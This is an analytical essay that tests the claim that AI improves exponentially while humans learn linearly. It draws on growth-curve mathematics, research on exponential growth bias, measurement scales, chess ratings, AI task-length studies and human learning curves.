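# Exponential machines, linear humans: can AI systems overtake human learning ability?

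## What does the comparison claim, and how is it used?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers get a computer to do a task by giving it examples or practice instead of writing out the rules. People who follow the field often compare its pace with that of human learning. The everyday version of the comparison is that machines improve exponentially and humans improve linearly, so machines will overtake us, probably sooner than we think. Versions of it appear in popular books, essays by AI executives and academic papers, including papers by people who would prefer AI to improve more slowly.

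The phrase "humans are linear" can mean that people learn linearly, gaining about the same amount of skill in each equal period of practice. It can also mean that people expect change to be linear, so they picture the world in ten years by extending the present rate of change. Neither claim implies the other. A chess student, for example, may improve in sudden jumps and still expect house prices to change at a steady rate. Testing the first claim requires learning curves, which plot performance against practice, data or training, while testing the second requires asking people to extrapolate a series of numbers and comparing their answers with the right ones. The best-known texts behind the comparison argue that people expect linear change, but those who repeat the argument tend to add the claim that people learn linearly.

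### Three shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it rises by the same amount in each equal period, and exponentially when it rises by the same factor. An example in Inference, an online review of the sciences, compares a series that starts at 1 and adds 10 at each step with one that starts at 1 and doubles. The table below adds a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is nearly exponential at first, then slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. A rumour in a school of 1,000 pupils might spread this way. The number who have heard it doubles every day at first, but growth slows once most pupils already know.

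| Step | Linear (adds 10) | Exponential (doubles) | Logistic (ceiling of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 51 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 151 | 32,768 | 970 |

At step 5, the doubling series is still behind the linear one and only one unit ahead of the logistic one. Someone with only the early values could not tell whether a process will reach 32,768 or level off below 1,000. Schonger and Sele (2021) remark in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all phenomena described as exponential have a limited carrying capacity, so a logistic model may fit better in the long run.

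In an exponential process, the quantity also takes the same time to double however large it gets. This doubling time is one step in the table.

### What "progress" can refer to

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A very small model might predict the price of a flat as *a* + *b* × floor area, where *a* and *b* are the parameters. Engineers train it by adjusting *a* and *b* until its predictions are close to the known prices of a set of flats. A language model works on the same principle but has billions of parameters. Software splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given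 date.

With these terms in hand, "progress" in the comparison can refer to at least five things:

- One person practising a skill, measured over hours or attempts.
- Humanity's shared knowledge, which builds up in books, tools and institutions over generations.
- One model during its training, whose errors fall as it works through more data.
- Successive frontier models over calendar time. Each point on such a chart is a different model, so the curve traces an industry and not a single learner.
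- The inputs to AI: training compute, chips, money. These show how much goes in. What comes out is a separate measurement.

The everyday comparison usually takes its human line from the top of this list and its machine line from the bottom. For example, it sets a pianist's practice record, measured in hours, against a chart of computing purchases, measured in years. It would be fairer to compare the pianist with a single model in training, and successive frontier models with humanity's shared knowledge. Even the second comparison is awkward, because the engineers who design the models are part of humanity, so their discoveries count on both sides.

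### From Turing to Kurzweil

The idea that machines will outlearn people is older than its exponential version. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed building a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. Turing drew no growth curve, and the advantages he named would matter even if a machine and a person learned at the same rate.

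I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism for acceleration. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good, too, made no claim that humans learn linearly, and human designers matter to his argument only because the machine surpasses them once.

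The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the contrast between straight lines and exponential curves the centre of the argument. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that most long-range forecasts rest on an "intuitive linear" view of technology. He offered two explanations. First, people get used to the pace around them and remember recent years best. Second, a short stretch of any exponential curve looks nearly straight, so recent experience seems to confirm the linear view. For example, the general public did not notice when the internet quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, but everyone noticed when it quadrupled from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later.

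Kurzweil predicted roughly 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the 2001 rate. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. His figure can be reconstructed if the first decade runs at twice the starting rate, the second at four times and the third at eight times. The first decade then yields 20 years of progress, the second 40, and half of the third another 40, which makes a century of progress in 25 calendar years, as he wrote. All ten decades together yield 20,460 years.

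The sum is correct, but its unit is weak because nobody can measure "a year of progress". Kurzweil could measure the computing speed that 1,000 dollars would buy, which he plotted for 49 machines across the twentieth century. He found it doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. That is good evidence about the price of calculation, but his wider claim, that the rate of technological "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade, depends on which inventions one counts. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, a discussion of his later book on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that he cherry-picked his examples. One participant offers transport as a field where decades of very rapid progress gave way to decades of stagnation.

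Retellings of the essay tend to leave out two of its points. First, Kurzweil wrote that each method delivers exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential, and then another has to take over. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. His long exponential is therefore a series of shorter curves that flatten, and it continues only as long as each successor arrives in time. Second, he described the capacity of the unenhanced brain as fixed, at roughly a hundred trillion connections, and did not claim that people learn linearly. The human line on his chart would be flat, and he expected people to escape this limit by merging with their machines.

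### The comparison today

Recent versions of the comparison keep Kurzweil's point about expectation but use different evidence. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked on game-playing programs at DeepMind, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* in September 2025. He wrote that commentators who conclude from a current model's mistakes that progress is stalling resemble people who dismissed the idea of a pandemic in early 2020 because Covid-19 case counts were low. He relied on a measure of what models can do, called the time horizon, which had then been doubling about every seven months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

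Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, bases his argument on the growth in computation used to train AI models. In *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time*, an essay for MIT Technology Review dated 8 April, Suleyman (2026) writes that people evolved on the savannah, where walking for two hours covers twice the distance of walking for one, and that this linear intuition fails them when they think about AI. He then reports that what goes into training a frontier model has grown a trillionfold since 2010, from roughly 10¹⁴ to over 10²⁶ operations. (He calls this training "data", but operations are a unit of computation.) That is about forty doublings in sixteen years. Inferring from this growth what the models can do, let alone whether they learn better than people, requires a further premise about how much ability each doubling adds.

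Both men work for companies that build AI, but critics of the industry also make the comparison. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write as ecological economists who fear what AI will do in a growth-oriented economy. They also argue that people tend to predict linear change, and warn that policymakers may therefore underestimate the speed of AI. They cite a seven-month doubling in the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete, and infer that AI systems become over three times more capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years.

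Twelve months at that pace does give a factor of about 3.3, but they extend a series that measures task length and read it as a measure of capability. A runner who can finish a marathon is not 42 times as athletic as one who can finish only a kilometre. "A thousand times as capable" has a definite meaning only if capability can be measured in units that add up, and task length does not show whether it can. O'Neill and colleagues themselves caution that the trend may not carry over to real-world work.

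Thomas Davenport, a writer on business analytics, took the opposite side some years earlier. In the International Institute for Analytics' *AI is a Linear — Not Exponential — Technology*, written soon after a 2018 survey of American executives that he cites, he argued that AI was certainly improving, but at a steady rate. One of his arguments was that researchers had worked on AI for over sixty years, and an exponential technology would have conquered the world by then. He quotes Manuela Veloso, then on leave as head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, who recalled that self-driving cars were just around the corner when she arrived in the mid-1980s and still just around the corner thirty years later.

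Davenport's other arguments are about organisations. AI takes over tasks rather than whole jobs, so a company needs many projects before its results change. Most companies also lack the training data, and skilled staff are scarce. In a 2017 survey, 76% of executives who knew the technology expected it to transform their companies substantially within three years, but Davenport saw no evidence of change at that speed.

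Davenport's historical argument does not work. Sixty slow years are compatible with exponential growth from a tiny base, as the early rows of the table show, and he wrote before the language models that prompted the current debate. His points about organisations hold up better, because compute can double every few months while an insurance company takes ten years to rebuild its claims department. Suleyman counts operations and Davenport looks at how companies change, so both could be right, but neither measures learning.

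### Exponential growth bias

Decades of experiments support the statement about expectation. Psychologists call the effect exponential growth bias. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", as quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*.

The classic study is *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975) by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. They showed people an invented pollution index that stood at 3 in 1970 and rose to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years, and asked for the value in 1979. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach roughly 22,000 in 1979. Ninety per cent of participants gave an answer below half of that.

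Their answers had a pattern. As Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, explain, people in these experiments behave as though they do multiply, but by far too small a factor. If the true series is

y = e^(bx),

then it grows by a factor of e^b at each step, while people continue it with a factor of αe^(βb). The researchers found α at 1 or slightly above, and β typically below 0.2. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for the pollution index, where b = 1. The imagined factor is then about 1.2 per year instead of 2.7, and five more years carry the index from 148 to only about 400. Strictly speaking, then, "people think linearly" is a simplification. The fitted model has them thinking in exponentials that are much too weak, which over a few steps look almost like a straight line.

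How badly people do depends on how the problem is presented. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that presenting the series as a decreasing one reduced the error considerably, and about a quarter of the participants who worked with numbers got the right answer. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. They continued linear trends precisely and with little bias, so the difficulty is specific to curves rather than to extrapolation in general.

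Covid-19 let researchers test how people perceive real exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) report three online studies with American participants, run in the second half of March 2020, when recorded cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, people guessed the national total for each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. The overestimates suggest that people were not simply complacent about the virus, since complacency would have made their guesses too low on all five days.

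In the second study, Lammers and colleagues told half the participants, in three sentences, that many people make this mistake and that cases were doubling every three days. This only partly corrected their picture of the curve. In the third, everyone was given the doubling time and estimated the total 15 days ahead, but one group had to write down four intermediate values first. That group's final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's. The researchers compared the two groups with each other, not with the number of cases that later occurred, so the result shows that working in steps helps people apply a doubling rule. It doesn't show whether cases would keep doubling at that rate for another 15 days.

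Presentation also affects how accurately people estimate exponential growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) reports that people estimated epidemic growth much more accurately when the data were drawn on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal factors. Knowing about the bias gives little protection against it. In the experiment behind *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of participants, depending on the wording, expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but they showed the bias themselves. They were less biased when growth was described in doubling times than in daily growth rates.

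The psychological claim is well supported, but it gives no support to the claim about AI. The experiments could identify bias only because the researchers knew the shape of the true curve. Wagenaar and Sagaria had made up their exponential index, and Lammers and colleagues had the official case counts. With AI, the shape of the curve is in dispute. If people tend to forecast in nearly straight lines whatever the process, they will do so whether AI progress is exponential or linear, so their forecasts cannot help anyone tell which it is. If progress is linear, the results of Ciccione and colleagues suggest that the forecasts would be about right.

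The bias does weaken the objection that things don't feel as if they are moving that fast, because exponential growth would not feel fast early on in any case. Schrittwieser's comparison with Covid is fair to that extent.

But the pandemic also shows that people who have learned to expect exponential growth can expect it for too long. The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March 2020. If they had kept doubling every three days, they would have passed 330 million, the whole population, in early May. The recorded count by then was a little over one million. An exponential forecast that was close in March was therefore too high by a factor of nearly 300 five weeks later.

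## Must an exponential curve overtake a linear one?

An exponentially growing quantity will eventually pass any linearly growing one. This is a theorem, and it holds however far behind the exponential quantity starts, as long as it starts above zero. The exponential quantity's yearly gains grow by the same factor as the quantity itself, so they eventually exceed the linear quantity's constant yearly gains. From then on, the gap closes faster every year.

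The theorem is about curves that continue for ever and share the same units. To apply it to machines and people, someone has to assume four things:

1. **A common scale.** One scale measures the ability of both machines and people.
2. **A straight human line.** People gain the same amount each year and do not speed up.
3. **A lasting growth rate.** The machine curve keeps growing by the same factor each year until it has caught up.
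4. **No low ceiling.** Nothing stops the machine curve below the human line.

If all four hold, machines overtake people. Suleyman's figures on training compute, for example, bear at most on the growth rate.

### A worked example

Suppose human level starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, while machine level starts at 1 and doubles every year. After t years, human level is 100 + 2t and machine level is 2^t. People lead by 112 to 64 after six years, but machines lead by 128 to 114 after seven. The table shows how the crossing time changes with the machine curve when the human line stays the same.

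| Machine curve | Formula | Years until it crosses the human line |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2^t | 6.8 |
| Doubles every two years | 2^(t/2) | 14 |
| Doubles every year from a tenth of the starting level | 0.1 × 2^t | 10.2 |
| Doubles at first, then levels off at 90 | logistic, ceiling of 90 | never |
| Adds 12 every year | 1 + 12t | 9.9 |

An error in the doubling time affects the wait much more than an error in the starting level. If the doubling time is twice as long, the wait roughly doubles, but a starting level ten times lower adds only 3.4 years. The wait is roughly the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed to close the initial gap. A hundredfold gap takes about 6.6 doublings, and a thousandfold gap takes about 10.

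How fast people improve has little effect on when machines overtake them. If people stopped learning and stayed at 100, machines would overtake them after 6.6 years instead of 6.8. If people learned ten times as fast and gained 20 a year, it would take 8 years. Even if people grew exponentially, by 5% a year, machines would pass them after about 7.1 years. So the argument holds even if people don't improve linearly, as long as machines grow by a larger factor than people for long enough. If both grew by the same factor, people would always stay a hundred times ahead.

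The machine curve doesn't have to be exponential either. The machine that adds 12 a year improves linearly, just as people do, but overtakes them because it gains more each year. For the first six years, it is even ahead of the machine that doubles every year. So AI could overtake people even if its progress were linear.

Early exponential growth does not guarantee that machines permanently overtake people if machine ability has a ceiling. A logistic curve that levels off at 90 never reaches the human line, which starts at 100. If the ceiling is 200, machines take the lead after about 8.1 years, but people retake it in year 50, when the human line reaches 200. Even without a ceiling, machines can fail to overtake people if their growth slows. A machine that doubles for five years, reaches 32 and then adds one unit a year keeps improving forever but falls further behind people, who add two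 units a year.

### Scales of measurement

The example didn't define a unit of "level", and without one the words "linear" and "exponential" may have no definite meaning. Psychologists had a version of this problem much earlier. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether it was possible to measure human sensation, and after seven years its members still disagreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed that they were arguing about what "measurement" means, and that there are several kinds. Apart from nominal scales, which only label things, like the numbers on football shirts, he distinguished three kinds of scale. The last column of the table applies his distinctions to growth.

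| Scale | What the numbers convey | Examples | Changes that keep the meaning | Growth claims that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | Any change that preserves the order | "It went up" |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | "It rose linearly" |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios, with a true zero | Length, weight, duration | Multiplying by a positive constant | "It rose linearly", "It rose exponentially" |

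*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's principle that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same when they switch between equally legitimate sets of numbers. Temperature shows why this matters for growth. If a room warms from 10 to 20 to 40 degrees Celsius, the number doubles twice, but the same readings in Fahrenheit are 50, 68 and 104, which do not rise by equal factors. A steady rise from 10 to 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is also steady in Fahrenheit, at 50, 68 and 86. An interval scale such as Celsius can therefore support a claim of linear growth, but a claim of exponential growth needs a ratio scale.

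Stevens wrote that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and that they have no need to define zero intelligence. If that is right, a statement such as "this model is twice as intelligent as the last one" has no clear meaning. On an ordinal scale, someone could label five successive models 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, or 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both series put the models in the same order, but the first looks exponential and the second looks linear.

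The second series is the base-2 logarithm of the first. Taking logarithms always turns an exponential curve into a straight line, because it turns equal factors into equal steps. Stevens thought this proper only for ratio scales, where ratios between values are meaningful. In the worked example, the logarithm of machine level is t, so machine growth becomes linear. The logarithm of human level rises only from 6.64 to 6.91 over ten years, so it is almost flat.

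The two curves still cross after 6.8 years. Any change of scale that preserves order also preserves who is ahead, so it can change the curves' shapes but not the date of an overtake. An ordinal comparison is therefore enough to judge whether machines have already passed people at some task. The scale does matter when extending a trend. If a model's level was 2 last year and is 4 now, a straight line on the ordinary scale gives 6 for next year, while a straight line on the logarithmic scale gives 8. A forecaster needs a reason to expect the trend to stay straight on one scale rather than the other.

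The shape of a curve also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress* argues that language models improve logarithmically, because they need vastly more training data for a modest gain in performance. Performance can still rise steadily over time if the data grow fast enough. For example, if each doubling of the data adds one point and the data double every year, performance rises by one point a year. The essay also objects that if progress were exponential, adding a single text to the training data would improve a model significantly. This doesn't follow, because exponential growth can be slow. If performance doubled with every billion texts, one more text would improve it by less than a millionth of one per cent. The essay is right, though, that progress in surges is neither linear nor exponential.

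### Chess ratings

Chess is one of the few skills with a widely used numerical scale. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, designed it so that the difference between two ratings would predict the result of a match. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) cites Stevens's classification and describes his ratings as an interval scale. A lead of 200 points is meant to represent the same difference in skill at every level, but a rating of 2000 does not mean twice the skill of 1000.

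In the version that Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, examines, a player with a lead of D points has odds of

odds = 10^(D/400).

A rating lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, and a lead of 50 points gives odds of about 1.33 to one. If a player gains 50 points every year while an opponent's rating stays the same, the player's odds against that opponent grow by a factor of about 1.33 each year.

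| Years | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 12 | 600 | 32 | 97% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

This player's rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially, and the expected score levels off as it nears 100%. All three columns describe the same games. A friend who saw only the scores might think the player had nearly stopped improving. The rating is a constant multiple of the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and that is why it rises in a straight line. (Strictly speaking, the odds here refer to points, not wins. The expected score counts a draw as half a win, and Berg found that equally rated players at 2500 and above draw about half of their games.)

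Elo put the same players on both an interval scale and a direct ratio scale. On the interval scale, a novice has 1000 points, an expert 2000 and a world champion 2700. On the ratio scale, where the ratio of two ratings gives the odds, they have 1,000, 316,200 and 17,780,000. In the 1960s someone proposed a direct ratio rating system to FIDE, the World Chess Federation, but Elo rejected it as cumbersome. If FIDE had adopted it, the same games would give an exponentially rising rating to a player who now gains a steady 50 points a year.

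Even on this scale, a given lead in points means slightly different odds for people than for chess programs. Berg compared the formula's predictions with about 2.1 million games between people and nearly 100,000 games between programs rated above 2900. People rated far below their opponents did somewhat better than the formula predicts, while programs in the same position did worse.

### Long tasks and small errors

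Tasks with many steps offer another way to turn small gains into exponential ones. Suppose that an AI system gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent of each other and that one error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to 50% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) develops this relation for any required success rate. At a 50% success rate, the relation gives the following task lengths.

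| Success per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps with a 50% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9 percentage points, and raising it again to 99.99% adds only 0.09, yet each improvement makes the feasible task ten times as long. When errors are rare, the feasible task length n is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length. A company that halved its model's error rate every year could correctly plot its progress as an exponential curve of task length or a nearly flat curve of accuracy.

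Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made up of short tasks can create an illusion of slowing progress. Someone who mostly needs short tasks done could reply that measuring progress by task length creates an illusion of acceleration. A translator who checks every sentence anyway gains little from a model that can now produce 6,931 sentences in a row without a mistake, but a company that wants to let a model work unsupervised for a week gains a lot.

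The calculation assumes a constant error rate. To test whether real models have one, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then presented words one at a time. The model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this experiment fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 steps. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not.

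Another experiment measured the longest sum that models could complete in one go with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were constant and independent, those figures would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. So a fivefold difference in task length can come from a difference in per-step accuracy that few people would notice on a short test.

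Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to working time instead of steps. He proposed that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The agent then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work correctly, it has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work correctly.

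In Ord's model, the length of task an agent can complete also depends heavily on the required success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length reaches 80% only on tasks about a third as long, and 99% only on tasks about one seventieth as long. The data roughly fit this, though the measured drop in length is larger. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR, found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were a quarter to a sixth as long as those they could complete half the time.

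Ord later abandoned the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and concluded that agents fail less often per minute as a task proceeds. But Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. Its average success is then 56% on 20-minute tasks and 41% on 40-minute tasks. If the risk were constant and the same for all tasks, 56% success on the shorter tasks would imply only 31% on the longer ones. The risk therefore seems to decline as a task proceeds, although it is constant within every task.

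Zhao suggests running the same tasks repeatedly and counting how often two runs both succeed. Applying this method to METR's data, he found no clear evidence of a declining risk for any model. He found evidence of a rising risk for five frontier models in an older version of the data, but in a newer version the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. His method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, so the question is still open.

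How the risk of failure changes during a task affects how fast task length grows, but not whether it grows exponentially. Suppose the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−λtᵏ). The risk of failure per minute is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Cutting λ to a tenth multiplies the feasible task length by 10^(1/k), which is 10 for k = 1, about 46 for k = 0.6 and about 3.2 for k = 2. If engineers cut λ by the same factor every year, task length grows exponentially in all three cases, but with very different doubling times.

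### Why percentages level off

The score on many AI tests is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. Such a score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't pass 100%. A score of 10% can double only three times, and a score of 60% can't double even once.

The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* applies this point to four charts in which Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, fitted exponential curves to percentage scores. One chart showed results on GDPval, which compares the work of AI models with that of human experts. The fitted curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. The post points out that the curve implied AI would beat human experts 110% of the time by the summer, which is impossible. On GPQA Diamond, another of the tests, scores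 ran from about 12% to about 94%, and the curve was already above the scores of the eight most recent models. Mollick had written elsewhere that, technically, he meant logistic improvement.

The blog post is right about the curves, but it goes too far when it treats the charts as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. If a model starts with even odds of answering a question correctly, and those odds grow ninefold with each new version, its scores will be 50%, 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%. The gains shrink from 40 points to about one, although the odds keep growing by the same factor. Scores on a fixed test level off for any model that keeps improving, so it would take a harder test to show whether ability is still growing at the old rate.

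Some tasks limit how well anyone, human or machine, can perform. In noughts and crosses, perfect play always secures at least a draw, so no machine can overtake a person who already plays perfectly. When a person is near the limit, the machine's growth rate hardly matters. But for most of the work people worry about losing to machines, nobody knows where the limit is or how close the best people are to it.

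### Hours and money

A supporter of the comparison can reply that some scales are not arbitrary. Hours of work and sums of money are measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so ten hours are twice as long as five. Sinha and colleagues point out that employers often pay people for their time, which may make task length a better guide to a model's economic value than its accuracy on short questions. Ord calls human working time a "common currency" for comparing very different kinds of tasks. The time-horizon trend that Schrittwieser relied on uses this scale.

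This reply works for claims about task length. A claim that the length of the software tasks a model can complete doubles every seven months has an exact meaning, and other researchers can check it. The same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but that line counts doublings rather than the hours of work that employers pay for.

The argument is less successful as a defence of a common scale for ability, because the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a machine. Ord notes that models fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve very quickly, yet can do in moments rote mathematics that would take a person an extremely long time. When machines overtake people also depends on how reliable they have to be. Ord calculates that, with a constant risk of failure and a seven-month doubling time, agents reach a given task length at 99% success about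 four years after they reach it at 50%. A 50% success rate may be enough for a company that can spot a failed attempt and run the task again, but a hospital that can't do this would have to wait for higher reliability.

People do not occupy a single point on this scale either. In the METR data that Ord discusses, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Part of the difference may come from averaging people of different ability. If the difference is real, a machine could overtake people on short tasks while remaining behind on long ones, so there would be no single crossing date.

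If ability is measured in money, people may not improve linearly even when machines improve exponentially. A worker whose pay rises by 3% every year is on an exponential curve, with a doubling time of about 23 years. Prices also change as machines improve. If software produces a thousand times as many translations, the fee for each will probably fall, so the income will not grow a thousandfold.

Practical scales, such as the length of a task or the price of the work, therefore support the claim that some results of AI development grow exponentially. They do not show that learning ability does, because they do not measure how much practice the worker needed to become able to do the task.

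## Is human learning linear?

If people learned linearly, each hour of practice would add the same amount of skill. Psychologists have plotted performance against practice since the late nineteenth century, and on most tasks they have found large early gains followed by smaller and smaller ones. But the same results can form a straight line when plotted on a different scale. A person's learning over a lifetime, or the knowledge that people build up over generations, can also grow differently from performance on a single task.

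### Practising a single skill

Most of the early experiments timed people. Someone repeats a small task, such as pressing the key that matches a light, and the experimenter records how long each attempt takes. In *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981), Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that these times follow a power law across a wide variety of tasks. In its simplest form, the law is

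T = B × N^(−c),

where T is the time taken on attempt N, B is the time taken on the first attempt, and c sets how fast the person improves. Take B = 16 seconds and c = 0.5. The fourth attempt then takes 8 seconds, the sixteenth takes 4 and the sixty-fourth takes 2. To halve the time, the person has to quadruple the total number of attempts.

Much of the evidence for this law came from averages over many people. For *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort went back to the records of individuals. They fitted competing formulas to 7,910 learning series from 475 people, and in all the unaveraged data sets an exponential formula fitted better than the power law:

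T = A + B × e^(−αN).

A is the fastest time the person can ever reach, and B is the initial gap between the person's time and that limit. Each attempt closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the equation describes exponential decay rather than exponential growth. Someone who starts at 18 seconds, has a limit of 2 seconds and halves the gap every ten attempts will take 10 seconds after ten attempts, 6 after twenty and 4 after thirty.

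Averaging can make such curves look like a power law. Suppose that a quick learner halves the gap every 5 attempts and a slow learner every 50. Their average gap halves after 13 attempts, halves again after another 37, and a third time after another 50. The average suggests that learning loses momentum, although neither learner's does. (Zhao's mixture of easy and hard tasks, which makes an AI agent's risk of failure seem to decline, misleads in the same way.)

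Both formulas also assume that people improve fastest at the beginning. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) called this a strong assumption and tested alternatives. In a clear majority of the experimental settings they analysed, they found support for a delayed exponential law, in which people improve slowly at first, before the familiar pattern of shrinking gains begins.

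None of these formulas gives a straight line. But nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, so response times would have to level off even if skill kept growing steadily. Researchers need a scale with no built-in limit to find out whether skill grows linearly.

### A straight line in log-odds

Log-odds are such a scale, and the largest recent study of practice uses them. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million answers by 6,946 learners, from late primary school to college. The answers came from 27 datasets in mathematics, science and language, recorded by tutoring programs, educational games and online courses.

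The researchers divided each subject into small skills. Working out 30 − 2 × 8, for example, requires a pupil to know that multiplication comes first. A pupil who simply works from left to right will still get 2 × 8 − 30 right, so the two problems may call for different skills. Each task that exercises a skill, with feedback on mistakes, counts as one practice opportunity. The model is then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = initial knowledge + learning rate × T,

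where p is the chance of a correct answer and T is the number of earlier opportunities to practise that skill. Initial knowledge and learning rate can both differ from student to student and from skill to skill.

Most students had attended a lecture or read a text before they began to practise, yet the typical student got only about 65% of the first answers right. Each practice opportunity then raised the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.1, and the typical student needed about seven opportunities to reach 80%, the researchers' threshold for mastery. The table extends the same linear trend to more opportunities.

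| Practice opportunities | Log-odds | Odds of a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 10 | 1.62 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 20 | 2.62 | 13.7 | 93% |
| 30 | 3.62 | 37.3 | 97% |

Every ten opportunities, the log-odds rise by the same amount and the odds grow by the same factor, doubling about every seven opportunities. Accuracy rises by 18 percentage points, then 10, then 4. As with the chess player's rating, all three columns describe the same answers. Anyone who calls this student's learning linear because the log-odds rise steadily must also accept that the odds grow exponentially.

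Koedinger and colleagues also assumed the straight line. They chose a model in which log-odds rise steadily and used the data to estimate the slope. Such a model gives a slope even if the true relation is curved, so the estimate does not show that the rise is steady.

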